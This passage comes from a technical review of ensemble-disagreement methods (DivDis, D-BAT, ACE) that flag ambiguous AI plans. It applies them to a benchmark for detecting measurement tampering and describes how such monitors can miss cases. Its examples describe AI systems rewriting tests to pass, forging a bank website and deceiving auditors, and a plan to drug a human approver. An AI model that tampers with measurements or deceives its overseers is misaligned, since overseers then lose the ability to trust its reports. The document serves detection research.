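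DivDis with two heads reached 82.4%. An ordinary ensemble of two separately trained networks reached 34.8%, and adding DivDis's selection step raised that to 36.0%. Labels from the target data helped the ensemble little because neither network was a good bird classifier. The method of Teney and colleagues, which makes models respond to different changes in the input, scored 33.4% in Lee and colleagues' implementation.

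They also removed the counterexamples from four pairs of attributes in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and from MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs. In MultiNLI, a classifier has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, and it can use words such as "never" as a shortcut for predicting "contradicts". The table gives worst-group accuracies for DivDis, a standard network and Group DRO, a method that concentrates training on the group with the highest loss.

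| Intended feature, with its shortcut | Standard network | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird type, background | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| Open mouth, lipstick | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| "Attractive", smiling | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| Wavy hair, high cheekbones | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| Heavy makeup, big lips | 23.0% | 21.7% | 73.5% |
| Sentence relation, negation word | 22.8% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

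Group DRO had no counterexamples to upweight, so DivDis came out well ahead in most of these comparisons. On wavy hair, however, it did worse than the standard network. Standard training may already have favoured the intended feature there. If so, making the heads differ could only hurt.

The results on label efficiency are the most encouraging for a system that has to question a busy approver. Lee and colleagues gave each method between 4 and 128 labelled target examples on Waterbirds-CC and a CelebA task. One rival method added these examples to its training set, and the other retrained only the last layer of a trained network on them. DivDis with 4 labels outperformed both rivals with 128. But neither rival used the unlabelled pool, so the advantage does not come only from having several heads.

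DivDis also did well on the paired digits and photographs from which standard networks had learned only the digits. When the label followed the photograph, DivDis exceeded 75% accuracy, while earlier methods did no better than chance. One actively chosen label was enough to select the right head, whereas random choice required 32 labels. Grad-CAM could also be used to select the head, because it showed that one head relied on the digit half of the image and the other on the photograph.

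A harder version of this test suggests that DivDis may miss features that are difficult to learn. Each image combined four small pictures, any of which was enough to predict the label in the source data. Lee and colleagues trained four heads and recorded the best accuracy that any head achieved on each kind of picture. It was 99.4% for handwritten digits, 75.1% for house numbers and 66.1% for clothes. For photographs of cars and trucks it was only 53.4%, where chance is 50% and a reference classifier reached 68.7%. There were as many heads as features, but none of them learned the hardest feature well. If the endorsement rule is much harder to learn than the other rules that fit the log, DivDis may also fail to produce a head that learns it.

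### Tests on less artificial data

On the original CelebA benchmark, where the training data contain some counterexamples to the shortcut, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of only 55.0%, with or without group labels for tuning. Just Train Twice, a method that retrains a network with more weight on its early mistakes, reached 81.1% when its developers could tune it with those labels and 40.6% when they could not. DivDis depended less on tuning, but 55% is weak for a task with two possible answers.

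Lee and colleagues argue that developers can tune DivDis with source data alone. On the original Waterbirds images, settings that gave high accuracy on held-out source data also tended to give high worst-group accuracy on target data. That would suit a company with no labelled examples of tampering. However, the source data in this experiment included the 240 mismatched birds, and the approval log has no equivalent examples.

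The largest test used Camelyon17, a set of microscope images used to test tumour recognition. DivDis trained on 455,954 labelled images and 600,030 unlabelled ones from a hospital outside the labelled set. It reached 90.4% accuracy on that hospital's images, compared with 86.7% for NoisyStudent, the best rival method that also used unlabelled data. DivDis can evidently handle large datasets. But nobody had planted a second rule in these images, so we cannot tell from the score what the heads disagreed about, or whether a pathologist would have found the disagreement meaningful.

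In the chest X-rays of collapsed lungs, the ambiguity arose naturally, and the drain was a known shortcut. Lee and colleagues measured AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one. DivDis raised AUC from 0.717 under standard training to 0.737 for patients without a drain, and hardly changed it for patients with one. Even this small gain relied on a pool with equal numbers of images with and without a drain, which someone could assemble only after discovering the shortcut.

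### Accuracy of one head and detection of ambiguity

The scores in these experiments are for a single head, usually the one DivDis selected. The company with the approval log would instead use the heads as an alarm, sending a plan to the approver whenever the heads disagreed. To judge that alarm, it would need to know how often the heads disagree on ambiguous plans and how often they disagree on unambiguous ones, but Lee and colleagues don't report either rate.

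A method can do well on one kind of score and fail completely on the other. Suppose the pool has 1,000 plans: 500 that resemble the log, 490 ordinary plans written in Portuguese, and 10 that would drug the approver. Two heads agree on the plans that resemble the log, give opposite answers on every Portuguese plan, and approve all ten drugging plans. If each head approves half of the pool, their mutual information is about 0.0002, almost the lowest possible. The approver then answers 16 questions about Portuguese plans, and DivDis keeps a head that classifies all the Portuguese plans correctly. That head classifies 99% of the pool correctly, but disagreement between the two heads raises the alarm for 490 ordinary plans and for none of the ten dangerous ones.

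An alarm also depends on the head that DivDis would discard. Shown a waterbird in a forest, the heads disagree reliably only if one follows the bird and the other the background. If each head followed its feature correctly on 82.4% of the pictures where bird and background are mismatched, and their errors were independent, they would disagree on about 71% of those pictures. Daniels and colleagues, who also apply their own method to tampered measurements, later scored both heads and found that DivDis performed relatively poorly on realistic datasets.

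Finally, an alarm needs a threshold, unlike active querying, which always takes the m highest scores even if the heads barely disagree. The company would have to decide how large a difference justifies interrupting the approver, and it couldn't check whether the threshold is low enough because it has no labelled plans that alter her.

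## D-BAT and ACE: how much disagreement to ask for, and on which inputs

An alarm for ambiguous plans needs classifiers that disagree on the plans the approval log leaves undecided and agree on the rest. DivDis trains its heads to give independent answers, so with balanced labels they disagree on about half the pool, regardless of how many plans are ambiguous. D-BAT trains classifiers to give opposite answers on every pool input. ACE, a later method, trains them to disagree on a developer-chosen fraction of the pool, starting with the inputs where they already differ most.

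How well each target works depends on the mix rate, the share of the pool on which the candidate concepts truly differ. If the endorsement rule and the role-holder rule give different answers on 50 of the company's 1,000 pool plans, the mix rate is 5%.

### D-BAT's loss

The name D-BAT is short for "diversity-by-disagreement training". For two classifiers and a pool input x, the method in *Agree to Disagree* uses the loss

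A(x) = −ln[ p₁(0) · p₂(1) + p₁(1) · p₂(0) ],

where p₁(0) is the probability that the first classifier gives to label 0, and so on. The sum in brackets is the chance that the classifiers would give opposite answers if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. If both give a plan a 90% chance of "approved", that chance is 0.18 and the loss is 1.71. If one of them switches to a 90% chance of "rejected", the chance rises to 0.82 and the loss falls to 0.20. Two classifiers that give every plan 50% have a loss of 0.69, so they cannot minimise it by being uncertain, as DivDis heads can.

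D-BAT trains the classifiers one after the other because training them together proved unstable. The first learns from the source data in the usual way and then stays fixed. The second minimises its ordinary loss on the source data plus α times the average of A(x) over the pool, where α sets the weight given to disagreement.

The justification is a worst-case argument. Suppose that some rule fits the source data and also gives the right answers on the pool. The first classifier's error on the pool is then at most its greatest disagreement with any rule g that fits the source data:

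error_pool(f₁) ≤ max_g P_pool( f₁(x) ≠ g(x) ).

Training the second classifier is an attempt to find that maximum. Rejectron does the same search, but then abstains on the inputs where the two classifiers differ. If the maximum were 30%, the first classifier could be wrong on at most 30% of the pool. But training may not reach the maximum, and then the estimate is too low. The rule that differs most from the first classifier also may not be the intended one. The endorsement rule differs from the role-holder rule on only 5% of the company's plans, while many strange rules that fit the log differ from the role-holder rule on far more.

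*Agree to Disagree* proves that D-BAT finds a second feature in one simple case. The proof assumes that colour and shape both match the label throughout the source data, that the first classifier relies on colour, and that colour and shape conflict on every pool input. Under these assumptions, a second classifier that minimises the loss relies on shape alone.

D-BAT's clearest experimental success used source images that each paired a handwritten zero with a coat or a one with a dress. When the test label followed the clothing, standard training scored 52.9% and D-BAT scored 94.8%. D-BAT scored 89.0% when its pool contained other kinds of clothing but no coats or dresses. When cars and trucks replaced the coats and dresses, D-BAT scored 73.3%, but only 58.0% if its pool contained other kinds of photographs. A pool of similar inputs can help, but in these tests it helped much less when the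 second feature was hard to learn.

The same paper tested whether disagreement could serve as a warning, which Lee and colleagues did not do for DivDis. It trained four classifiers on five categories of photographs, used five other categories as the pool, and tested them on images from a different collection. Ordinary ensembles often assigned these images to one of the five familiar categories with a probability above 0.9, while most of the D-BAT ensemble's probabilities were below 0.7. On familiar images, the D-BAT ensemble's accuracy was 91.2%, compared with 92% for an ordinary ensemble.

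This is useful evidence that D-BAT can flag unfamiliar inputs, but an unfamiliar plan isn't necessarily ambiguous. Classifiers that disagree on everything new would send the approver a plan to buy a printer as well as the coffee plan.

The paper warns of a related failure. If pool inputs are easy to tell apart from source inputs, the second classifier can satisfy the loss without learning another feature. Suppose every plan in the log is dated this year and every plan in the pool is dated next year. The second classifier could follow the role-holder rule for this year's plans and reverse it for next year's. It would then fit the log perfectly and disagree with the first classifier on the entire pool without learning anything about endorsement.

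### What happens when the mix rate is wrong for the method

Benoit and colleagues compared D-BAT with a version of DivDis that also trains its classifiers in sequence. They began with Lee and colleagues' points in a square, which have labels only in the upper-left and lower-right quarters. The intended rule separates left from right, but the first classifier has learned to separate top from bottom. The two rules conflict in the other two quarters, so the mix rate is the share of pool points that lie there. The second classifier has to use a straight boundary.

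| Mix rate | Second classifier under D-BAT | Second classifier under sequential DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | The intended left–right rule | A diagonal boundary between the two rules |
| 50% | The top–bottom rule with its answers reversed | The intended left–right rule |

At a mix rate of 50%, D-BAT's second classifier is wrong on every labelled example. Half of the pool lies in the familiar quarters, where the first classifier is right, and the D-BAT loss penalises the second for agreeing with it even there. If both classifiers are fully confident, one agreement makes the loss infinite, and accuracy on the labelled data cannot compensate. DivDis fails at a mix rate of 100% because independent classifiers have to agree on half the pool. The boundary therefore runs through the middle of the conflicting quarters and follows neither rule.

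Benoit and colleagues found the same pattern when they paired digits with photographs of cars and trucks. D-BAT did best at a mix rate of 100% and DivDis at 50%, and accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points at other rates. Adjusting the weight on disagreement or training more classifiers did not recover the lost accuracy.

The differences were much smaller on celebrity portraits, where the classifiers had to identify hair colour and could use gender as a shortcut. D-BAT's accuracy was 84.6% at a mix rate of 100% and 82.8% at 50%, while sequential DivDis reached 84.8% and 86.1%. Having some conflicting portraits in the pool mattered more than having the ideal share of them, since the scores fell to 74.6% and 73.2% when there were none.

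### The network's part in choosing the second rule

Even with a suitable pool, the network's design and earlier training affect which rules the classifiers learn. Benoit and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds-CC, the dataset in which background predicts every training label. When the network had already been trained on labelled photographs, its worst-group accuracy was 67.7% with D-BAT and 70.5% with DivDis. Without that earlier training, it was 15.0% and 25.0%. Lee and colleagues reported a higher DivDis score of 82.4%, but the two teams used different builds of the dataset, and Benoit and colleagues turned off DivDis's usual random alterations of the training images.

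No network was best on every dataset. On Office-Home, a collection of images of 65 kinds of everyday objects, a vision transformer reached 79.2% with D-BAT, compared with 58.2% for the ResNet-50. On the bird dataset, the same transformer did worse than the ResNet-50 with both D-BAT and DivDis, and scored only 22.7% with DivDis.

The right network also depends on the pool. Benoit and colleagues showed this with a dataset built around two artificial rules, both of which agreed with the intended labels on all the training images. A simple multilayer network readily learns one rule, and the image network ResNet-18 learns the other. The researchers then trained D-BAT with each network on two different pools.

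| Pool | Multilayer network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Always contradicts the multilayer network's favoured rule | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| Always contradicts ResNet-18's favoured rule | 55.4% | 77.0% |

D-BAT did well when the pool contradicted the rule that its first classifier had learned, and did little better than chance otherwise. To assemble the best pool for D-BAT, a company would therefore have to know which unintended rule its classifier is likely to learn.

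Benoit and colleagues also checked whether the classifiers gave arbitrary answers on new images. They labelled a set of images with a classifier's answers, trained two new networks on those labels from different random starts, and measured how often the two agreed on further images. The networks agreed on 82% of images when trained on D-BAT's answers and 81% when trained on DivDis's, compared with 83% for the intended labels and 63% for random ones. On the intended task, the D-BAT and DivDis classifiers scored 60.1% and 57.3%, where chance is 50%. They had learned regular patterns other than the intended one. Two approval classifiers could likewise disagree about a plan in a consistent way, for a reason that means nothing to the approver.

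### Disagreement on hard training examples

Many developers have no separate pool. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, adapted D-BAT's loss to work with labelled training data alone. Their method penalises classifiers for agreeing on training examples that the ensemble finds hard. The weight on example n is

wₙ = lossₙ / (average loss in the batch)².

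Early in training the average loss is high, so the weights are small. A loss of 4 in a batch that averages 2 gives an example a weight of 1, while later in training a loss of 0.4 in a batch that averages 0.2 gives a weight of 10. To save computation, the method compares one random pair of classifiers in each batch and trains only the last two layers of a network already trained on other images.

These savings allowed training on ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs. On ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, an ensemble of 50 classifiers reached 50.6% accuracy, compared with 38.8% for an ordinary ensemble of the same size.

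The results for detecting unfamiliar images are harder to interpret. Rubinstein and colleagues counted how many different answers five classifiers gave to each image. The ensemble that was best at detecting images of unfamiliar things averaged 1.36 answers on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 4.68 on photographs of plants and animals from outside ImageNet's categories, which is how an alarm should behave. But the ensemble that was best at detecting corrupted images averaged 5.00 answers even on ordinary photographs. At most one of five different answers can be right, so these classifiers cannot all be plausible readings of the labels. This ensemble detected corruption only through a finer score, which depends on the classifiers' probabilities and was slightly higher for corrupted images.

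For the approval log, the method would make the classifiers disagree on the wrong inputs. The endorsement rule and the role-holder rule agree on every entry, including the hard ones, so any disagreement there means a classifier contradicts a correct label. Hard entries are likely to be close calls over cost or usefulness, so making the classifiers disagree on them would not directly train them to learn two meanings of "approved".

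### When training maximises disagreement

D-BAT's smooth loss is a stand-in for what its designers want to maximise, which is the number of pool inputs on which two classifiers give different answers. A count cannot guide training directly, because a small adjustment to a network usually leaves it unchanged. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, investigated whether minimising such stand-ins maximises the real quantity. With D-BAT's choices, that quantity is

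d(f) = α · P_pool( f(x) ≠ h(x) ) − P_source( f(x) ≠ y ),

where h is the fixed first classifier, f is the one in training and y is the correct source label. A stand-in is Bayes consistent if any sequence of classifiers that brings it to its best possible value also brings d to its maximum.

Marchant and colleagues proved that two existing stand-ins are not consistent. In some regions of the input space, the classifier that minimises the stand-in gives a different answer from the one that maximises d. Other researchers had used these stand-ins to bound a model's error on new data and to detect harmful changes in data. Marchant and colleagues note that D-BAT's loss has no proof of consistency either. They designed a new disagreement loss and proved that it is consistent when combined with the usual loss on source data. It found more disagreement than the existing losses in almost 80% of their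 experimental comparisons.

Finding the true maximum is useful for bounding error, but it could make an ambiguity alarm worse. Suppose that h is right on the source data and that f may be any function at all. Reversing h's answer on an input x then increases d whenever

α · P_pool(x) > P_source(x).

The best f therefore contradicts h on any input that is common enough in the pool relative to the source data, whatever the input contains. If the log has no plans in Portuguese and the pool has some, f contradicts h on all of them. Better optimisation would bring D-BAT closer to being a novelty detector of this kind, except where the network's bias towards simple rules prevents it.

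### ACE and selective disagreement

ACE, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, does not penalise agreement on most of the pool. Daniels and colleagues developed it partly at Aligned AI, a company that helped fund the work and has applied for a patent on the method.

Aligned AI had published a small benchmark for the same problem, HappyFaces, in 2022. Its labelled images show smiling faces with the word "HAPPY" written on them and sad faces with the word "SAD". A classifier can get every label right by using either the expression or the word. Some of the unlabelled images combine a smile with "SAD" or a sad face with "HAPPY", and the challenge is to use them to learn both classifiers.

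ACE sorts such conflicts into disagreement groups, one for each combination of answers in which at least two concepts differ. Two yes-or-no concepts have two groups, and three have six. For the approval log, one group contains plans that the endorsement rule rejects and the role-holder rule approves, such as the coffee plan. The other contains plans that the endorsement rule approves and the role-holder rule rejects, such as a plan that the current approver welcomes but that hands her role to a stricter successor, who will then reject it.

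Before training, the developer sets a lower bound on the share of the pool in each group. ACE then repeats the following steps:

1. For each pool input and each group, multiply the probabilities that the heads give to that group's answers.
2. For each group, select the k inputs with the highest products, where k is the group's lower bound times the number of pool inputs.
3. Treat the group's answers as the correct labels for those inputs, and adjust the heads to fit both these temporary labels and the source labels.
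4. Compute the products again and make a new selection.

Steps 2 and 3 alternate because choosing the top k inputs has no gradient that training could follow. With two heads, the loss on the pool is

(1/k₀₁) Σ_{x in top(0,1)} [ −ln p₁(0|x) − ln p₂(1|x) ] + (1/k₁₀) Σ_{x in top(1,0)} [ −ln p₁(1|x) − ln p₂(0|x) ].

An input outside both selections adds nothing to the loss, so the heads can agree on it freely. Here is how one selection might look for the group in which the first head rejects a plan and the second approves it:

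| Plan in the pool | First head's probability of "approved" | Second head's probability of "approved" | Product for this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a printer | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.05 |
| Renew a software licence | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Hire a contractor (written in Portuguese) | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Drug the approver's coffee | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.39 |

If k is 1, ACE selects the coffee plan. The next adjustment lowers the first head's probability of approval for that plan and raises the second's. Their probabilities for other plans that the network represents similarly will tend to shift the same way, so a slight initial difference between the heads can grow into two distinct rules.

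The same process can amplify a trivial difference. If both heads had started out 99% sure that the coffee plan is approved, its product would be only 0.01, and ACE would have selected the contractor. The method depends on the heads differing in the right way at the start, which a strong simplicity bias can prevent.

In the experiments, ACE selected inputs anew in every batch, which for image datasets contained 64 pool inputs. With a total bound of 10% split evenly between two groups, it selected three inputs for each group. The bound rose steadily from zero during training so that ACE did not require much disagreement before the heads had learned anything.

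### When the correct concepts have the lowest loss

Daniels and colleagues compared ACE, DivDis and D-BAT by working out when each loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that no set of heads can achieve a lower loss than heads that reproduce the true concepts exactly. They proved these conditions for the case of two concepts that always agree in the source data.

| Method | The true concepts have the lowest loss if and only if | Mix rate, if each concept splits the pool evenly |
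|---|---|---|
| DivDis | Their answers on the pool have zero mutual information | Exactly 50% |
| D-BAT | Their answers are opposite on every pool input | Exactly 100% |
| ACE | The lower bound for each group is no higher than the group's true share | Any rate, if the bounds are low enough |

The argument for ACE is that heads that reproduce the concepts have a loss of zero if each group has at least k members in the pool, because they select only real members. If a group has fewer than k members, the selection must include an input that doesn't belong to it, and accurate heads have a positive loss because they classify that input correctly.

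The condition for DivDis changes when labels are unbalanced. Daniels and colleagues give the frequencies of each label for the portraits with hair colour and gender when 10% of the pool is mismatched. Heads with those frequencies would be independent only if they disagreed on about 40% of the portraits, so the DivDis loss favours four times as much disagreement as the pool contains.

A proper scoring rule offers only a modest guarantee. Daniels and colleagues point out that ordinary training on the source data also satisfies the definition, because it never penalises the true concepts, but it doesn't help find them. ACE's loss on the pool is zero for any heads that confidently disagree on enough inputs. A pair of heads in which one approves plans in Portuguese and the other rejects them could have as low a loss as the endorsement rule and the role-holder rule.

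### Tests at different mix rates

Daniels and colleagues tested the three methods on six datasets with complete correlation: the points in a square, two sets of paired images, the birds, the portraits and the sentence pairs. They built pools with mix rates of 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, trained two heads or networks each time, and ran ACE with total bounds of 10% and 50%. They scored each method by its accuracy on both concepts, which is more relevant to an alarm than the accuracy of a single chosen head.

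The results mostly followed the theory:

- ACE with a bound of 10% did best when the mix rate was 10%, and its advantage shrank as the mix rate rose.
- ACE with a bound of 50% did best at mix rates of 50% and above, but poorly below that.
- DivDis had its best results at 50% and got worse in both directions.
- D-BAT had its best results at 100%, but its median accuracy was low at every mix rate.

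The last result may partly reflect how the researchers ran D-BAT. D-BAT needs two separate networks, so they trained each with half the batch size and for half as many passes through the data. They also had no target labels for tuning the weight on disagreement, and their own rule for choosing that weight suits ACE better.

A separate test used the original Waterbirds training data, which include a few birds on mismatched backgrounds. Half of the test images are mismatched, so the pool was well suited to DivDis and to ACE with a bound of 50%.

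| Method | Bird, average | Background, average | Bird, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, bound 50% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, bound 10% | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| Standard training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |

The 3.2-point difference between ACE and DivDis in the last column is small, given that DivDis's score had a standard deviation of 8.1 points. The difference in the background column is much clearer. DivDis found a good bird classifier but a mediocre background classifier, whereas ACE with the higher bound found good classifiers for both. This result matters more for an alarm, because an alarm depends on both heads.

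D-BAT's accuracy on birds averaged 60.2% and varied by 19.4 points, whereas *Agree to Disagree* reports 88.7% on Waterbirds. Daniels and colleagues suggest that D-BAT's first network had learned a blend of bird and background, so a second network that contradicts it will not isolate either one. When they trained the first network on background labels, the second network's average accuracy on birds rose to 89.6%. Needing a first network that has cleanly learned one rule is a problem for approvals, because nobody has labels for the unintended rule.

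These scores also benefit from information a developer would not have, because the researchers used the true test labels to decide which head to score on which concept. This is a reasonable way to measure whether the heads learned both concepts, but the company would still have to find out which head, if either, followed the approver's endorsement.

### Choosing the bound

The tests show that ACE needs a bound below the true mix rate, but not far below it. Daniels and colleagues propose estimating the right bound by training ACE many times with different bounds and comparing the losses on held-out source and pool data. The loss is an average over the selected inputs, so in theory it stays about the same as the bound rises, until the bound exceeds the true mix rate and ACE has to select inputs on which the concepts agree.

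Suppose a pool contains 100 true members of one disagreement group, and both heads follow their concepts with 99% confidence. If ACE selects those 100 inputs, the average loss is about 0.02. If it selects 200, both heads confidently agree on the other 100, each of which has a loss of about 4.6, so the average rises to 2.3. The developer would then go back to a lower bound.

In tests on four image datasets, this signal was very strong for artificial pairs of images and moderately strong for birds and portraits. Daniels and colleagues suggest taking the highest bound whose loss is still within the best 20th percentile. They chose that threshold after seeing the true mix rates and test results, call it ad hoc, and do not report whether it works on other datasets. The search also takes a lot of compute, and could be harder still if only a few plans in the pool alter the approver.

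The developer must also choose whether ACE divides the required disagreements evenly between the two groups or selects the most likely ones from both groups combined. In the portraits, one kind of mismatch accounts for 49% of the pool and the other for only 1%, so dividing a 50% bound evenly would require 25% from each group, far more than the smaller one contains. Selecting from the combined groups worked better on the unbalanced datasets but worse on the balanced ones, so the developer needs some idea of how the concepts conflict before training begins.

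Developers can make better use of unlabelled data with ACE when choosing between training settings. Daniels and colleagues found no correlation between DivDis's loss on source data and its accuracy on the concepts, although Lee and colleagues had argued that developers can tune DivDis by its performance on source data. For ACE, a lower source loss tended to go with worse accuracy. This is because a head that relies entirely on the shortcut can fit the source data perfectly when the shortcut and the intended concept are completely correlated. When Daniels and colleagues added the loss on the unlabelled pool, the combined loss predicted ACE's accuracy almost perfectly. This correlation may not hold for a pool of business plans, because these datasets had concepts chosen in advance and pools with clear examples of the concepts conflicting.

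### Disagreement over unrelated features

Besides the choice of bound, Daniels and colleagues acknowledge a second fundamental limitation, that heads may learn to disagree over features unrelated to the intended concepts. ACE limits how much the heads have to disagree, but the developer cannot specify what they should disagree about. If 5% of the plans in the pool are in Portuguese and 5% alter the approver, the heads can satisfy a 5% bound by disagreeing on either group.

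ACE has one advantage over DivDis here because it favours boundaries that pass through sparsely populated regions of the network's internal representation. If human concepts form separate clusters there, a confident head's boundary is more likely to run between them than through them. Daniels and colleagues base this expectation on the hypothesis that people and neural networks tend to form similar abstractions. But plans in Portuguese would probably form a tight cluster too, so this preference would not rule out a head that detects Portuguese.

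They suggest combining ACE with techniques that train a network to represent source and pool inputs similarly. That could remove irrelevant differences, such as language. But drugging the approver is also a difference between the pool and the log, so a network that learns to ignore whatever is new in the pool might ignore the drug too.

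## Detecting tampered measurements with diverse classifiers

Daniels and colleagues also tried ACE and DivDis on detecting measurement tampering, a problem much closer to the approval log than classifying birds and celebrity portraits. In measurement tampering, an AI system manipulates several measurements of an outcome so that they all look good even though the outcome hasn't happened. For example, a coding system might rewrite a program's tests so that they pass, instead of making the program work. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, provides four datasets for comparing methods that detect this.

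### Trusted and untrusted examples

Each example in the benchmark has a text describing some actions, the results of several yes-or-no measurements, and a label for the true outcome. In the trusted set, the measurements always match the true outcome because the actions are simple enough for people to understand, but in the untrusted set, the measurements can be wrong. Researchers can use the true labels of untrusted examples to score detection methods, but not to train them.

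An untrusted example whose measurements are all positive is a real positive if the outcome happened and a fake positive if it did not. The task is to tell real positives from fake ones.

Data of this kind could arise when developers first train a system to imitate people, whose actions they understand, and then train it by reward until they can no longer follow what it does. The approval log can be treated similarly. The logged plans are the trusted set, and next year's plans are the untrusted set. A later yes from whoever holds the approver's role corresponds to the measurements, and the present approver's informed endorsement corresponds to the true outcome.

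### A stolen diamond and a forged bank website

The texts in the first dataset, Diamond in a Vault, are short Python programs. Each program creates a vault containing a diamond, and then a protector and a robber take turns changing the vault. The true outcome is positive if the diamond is still in the vault at the end. Three measurements check whether the shiniest object in the vault has a shine of 5, whether the hardest object has a hardness of 5, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond".

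In one real positive, the protector adds a piece of shiny glass and the robber takes the glass, leaving the diamond. In one fake positive, the robber takes the diamond, but all three measurements are still positive because the protector has put in a rock as hard as a diamond, replaced the function that reports shine with one that always returns 5, and rewritten the printed description to list a diamond.

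Roger and colleagues wrote 29 templates for actions that cannot lead to tampering and 76 for harder actions, some of which can. They generated 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones for training. Of the untrusted programs, 40% are real positives and 10% are fake positives. All three measurements are negative in 35%, and they contradict one another in the remaining 15%.

The second dataset, Generated Stories, is closer to the case of a company that evaluates plans. GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI, wrote stories in which an AI system has to reach a profit target by a deadline and describes its plan. The stories stop before the system carries out the plan. GPT-4 then predicted what an auditor would find by looking at the bank's website, telephoning the bank and analysing the company's transactions. These three predictions are the measurements. For the true outcome, GPT-4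 answered whether the account would really contain the money.

In one real positive, a system called Argos plans to earn a billion dollars in two years by patenting applications in quantum computing, biogenetics and renewable energy. In one fake positive, a system has two months to earn five billion dollars and plans to make its overseers believe it has succeeded by forging the bank's website, sending the auditor a deceptive email directing them to it, and inventing a network of transaction records.

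A detector cannot do well on the stories just by flagging crime, because Roger and colleagues included some in which the system really earns the money, but by hacking, identity theft or forgery. In others, someone else interferes with the audit to make the system look unsuccessful.

### What the score measures

The benchmark scores a method by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a random real positive a higher score than a random fake positive. If a detector gives two real positives scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two fake positives scores of 0.7 and 0.2, it orders three of the four pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

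Both members of each pair come from the untrusted set, so a classifier that only detects unfamiliar text should also score about 0.5, unless the fake positives look more unfamiliar than the real ones. This test is therefore harder than the D-BAT experiment on unfamiliar photographs, where a detector could succeed by flagging anything new.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful alarm. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a monitor for language-model agents had an AUROC of 0.957 on one dataset, but at a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5%, it caught only 64% of the cases it should have caught. If a monitor with those rates checked 10,000 plans, ten of which would drug the approver, it would catch about six of the ten and could also flag around 500 ordinary plans.

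Roger and colleagues found a way to choose a threshold without labels, at least for the diamonds. They plotted a detector's scores for all the positive examples, fitted two overlapping bell curves to them, and treated the lower curve as the fake positives. They aimed to let through 5% of the fake positives, and two different detectors let through 3.8% and 3.5%. The company with the approval log could try this, but ten plans among 10,000 would hardly form a visible second curve. The researchers also warn that real data may form several clusters.

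### Methods that use the measurements

The benchmark's methods train a language model to predict the sensors' measurements from the text. To do this, the model may have to infer what happened to the diamond, so its internal representation of the text may contain the true outcome. Several methods then look for that outcome with a probe, a small classifier that takes this representation as input.

| Method | What it trains | Why it might work |
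|---|---|---|
| Trusted fine-tuning | The whole network, to predict positive measurements on trusted examples only | The true outcome may be easier to learn than the combined measurements |
| Measurement prediction | The whole network, to predict the measurements on both sets | The network may be less certain when a positive result depends on tampering |
| Probing for evidence of tampering | A probe that separates trusted examples from untrusted ones with contradictory measurements | Failed tampering may resemble successful tampering |
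| Dirtiness probing | A probe that separates trusted positives from untrusted positives | Fake positives may look stranger than real ones |
| Probing after concept erasure | A probe on trusted examples, after removing the information that best separates positive from negative measurements | The probe has to rely on something other than the measurements |
| Exclusion fine-tuning | The whole network, without training its overall verdict on untrusted positives | The network may never learn to connect signs of tampering with a positive verdict |

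Trusted fine-tuning and measurement prediction are the simple baselines. The other four methods beat them on the diamond dataset. On the story dataset, the three probes in the table beat the baselines, while exclusion fine-tuning did poorly. No method beat the baselines on a third dataset, where the task is to judge whether a computer program is correct, given some tests that it passes.

Some of the success on the diamonds dataset may have little to do with detecting where the diamond is. With CodeGen-350M, dirtiness probing reached an AUROC of 0.91, although it is trained only to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones. Fake positives in that dataset must therefore look noticeably stranger than real ones. Roger and colleagues also replaced Python's keywords and symbols with arbitrary letters, and the scores hardly changed. They took this as a hint that the models relied mostly on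 patterns in the dataset and little on knowledge of code.

A method can also work when the reasoning behind it is wrong. Exclusion fine-tuning scored 0.89 on the diamonds, but a version without the part meant to preserve the network's knowledge of individual measurements scored 0.90. Roger and colleagues concluded that the method probably did not work for the reason they had proposed.

### ACE and DivDis on the benchmark

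For a diverse-hypothesis method, the benchmark is a case of complete correlation, because "the diamond is there" and "all the measurements are positive" always agree on trusted examples. They differ on the fake positives. Daniels and colleagues used the trusted set as labelled source data and the untrusted set as an unlabelled pool. ACE's loss therefore ignored the measurements on untrusted examples, whereas probing for evidence of tampering depends on them. The network may still have benefited from those measurements, since the standard procedure starts with a model already trained to predict measurements on both sets.

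They used CodeGen-350M, a code model with about 350 million parameters, for the diamonds and Pythia-1B, a general language model with about a billion, for the stories. They averaged the results over eight random seeds. About 10% of the untrusted examples were fake positives, and they required ACE's heads to disagree on at least 10% of the pool. The test set contained equal numbers of real and fake positives.

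| Method | Diamond in a Vault | Generated Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Probing for evidence of tampering | 0.985 | 0.961 |
| ACE | Within 1% of the best method | Well above the baselines, below the best method |
| DivDis | Above the baselines, below ACE | Above the baselines, further below ACE |

This is probably the best experimental evidence that diverse classifiers could help with the approval problem. Given only the text of the untrusted examples, ACE ranked honest successes above faked ones on the diamonds almost as well as a method built specifically to detect tampering. The stories are stronger evidence in one respect, because their plans are in ordinary prose and some of the honest successes involve forgery and hacking.

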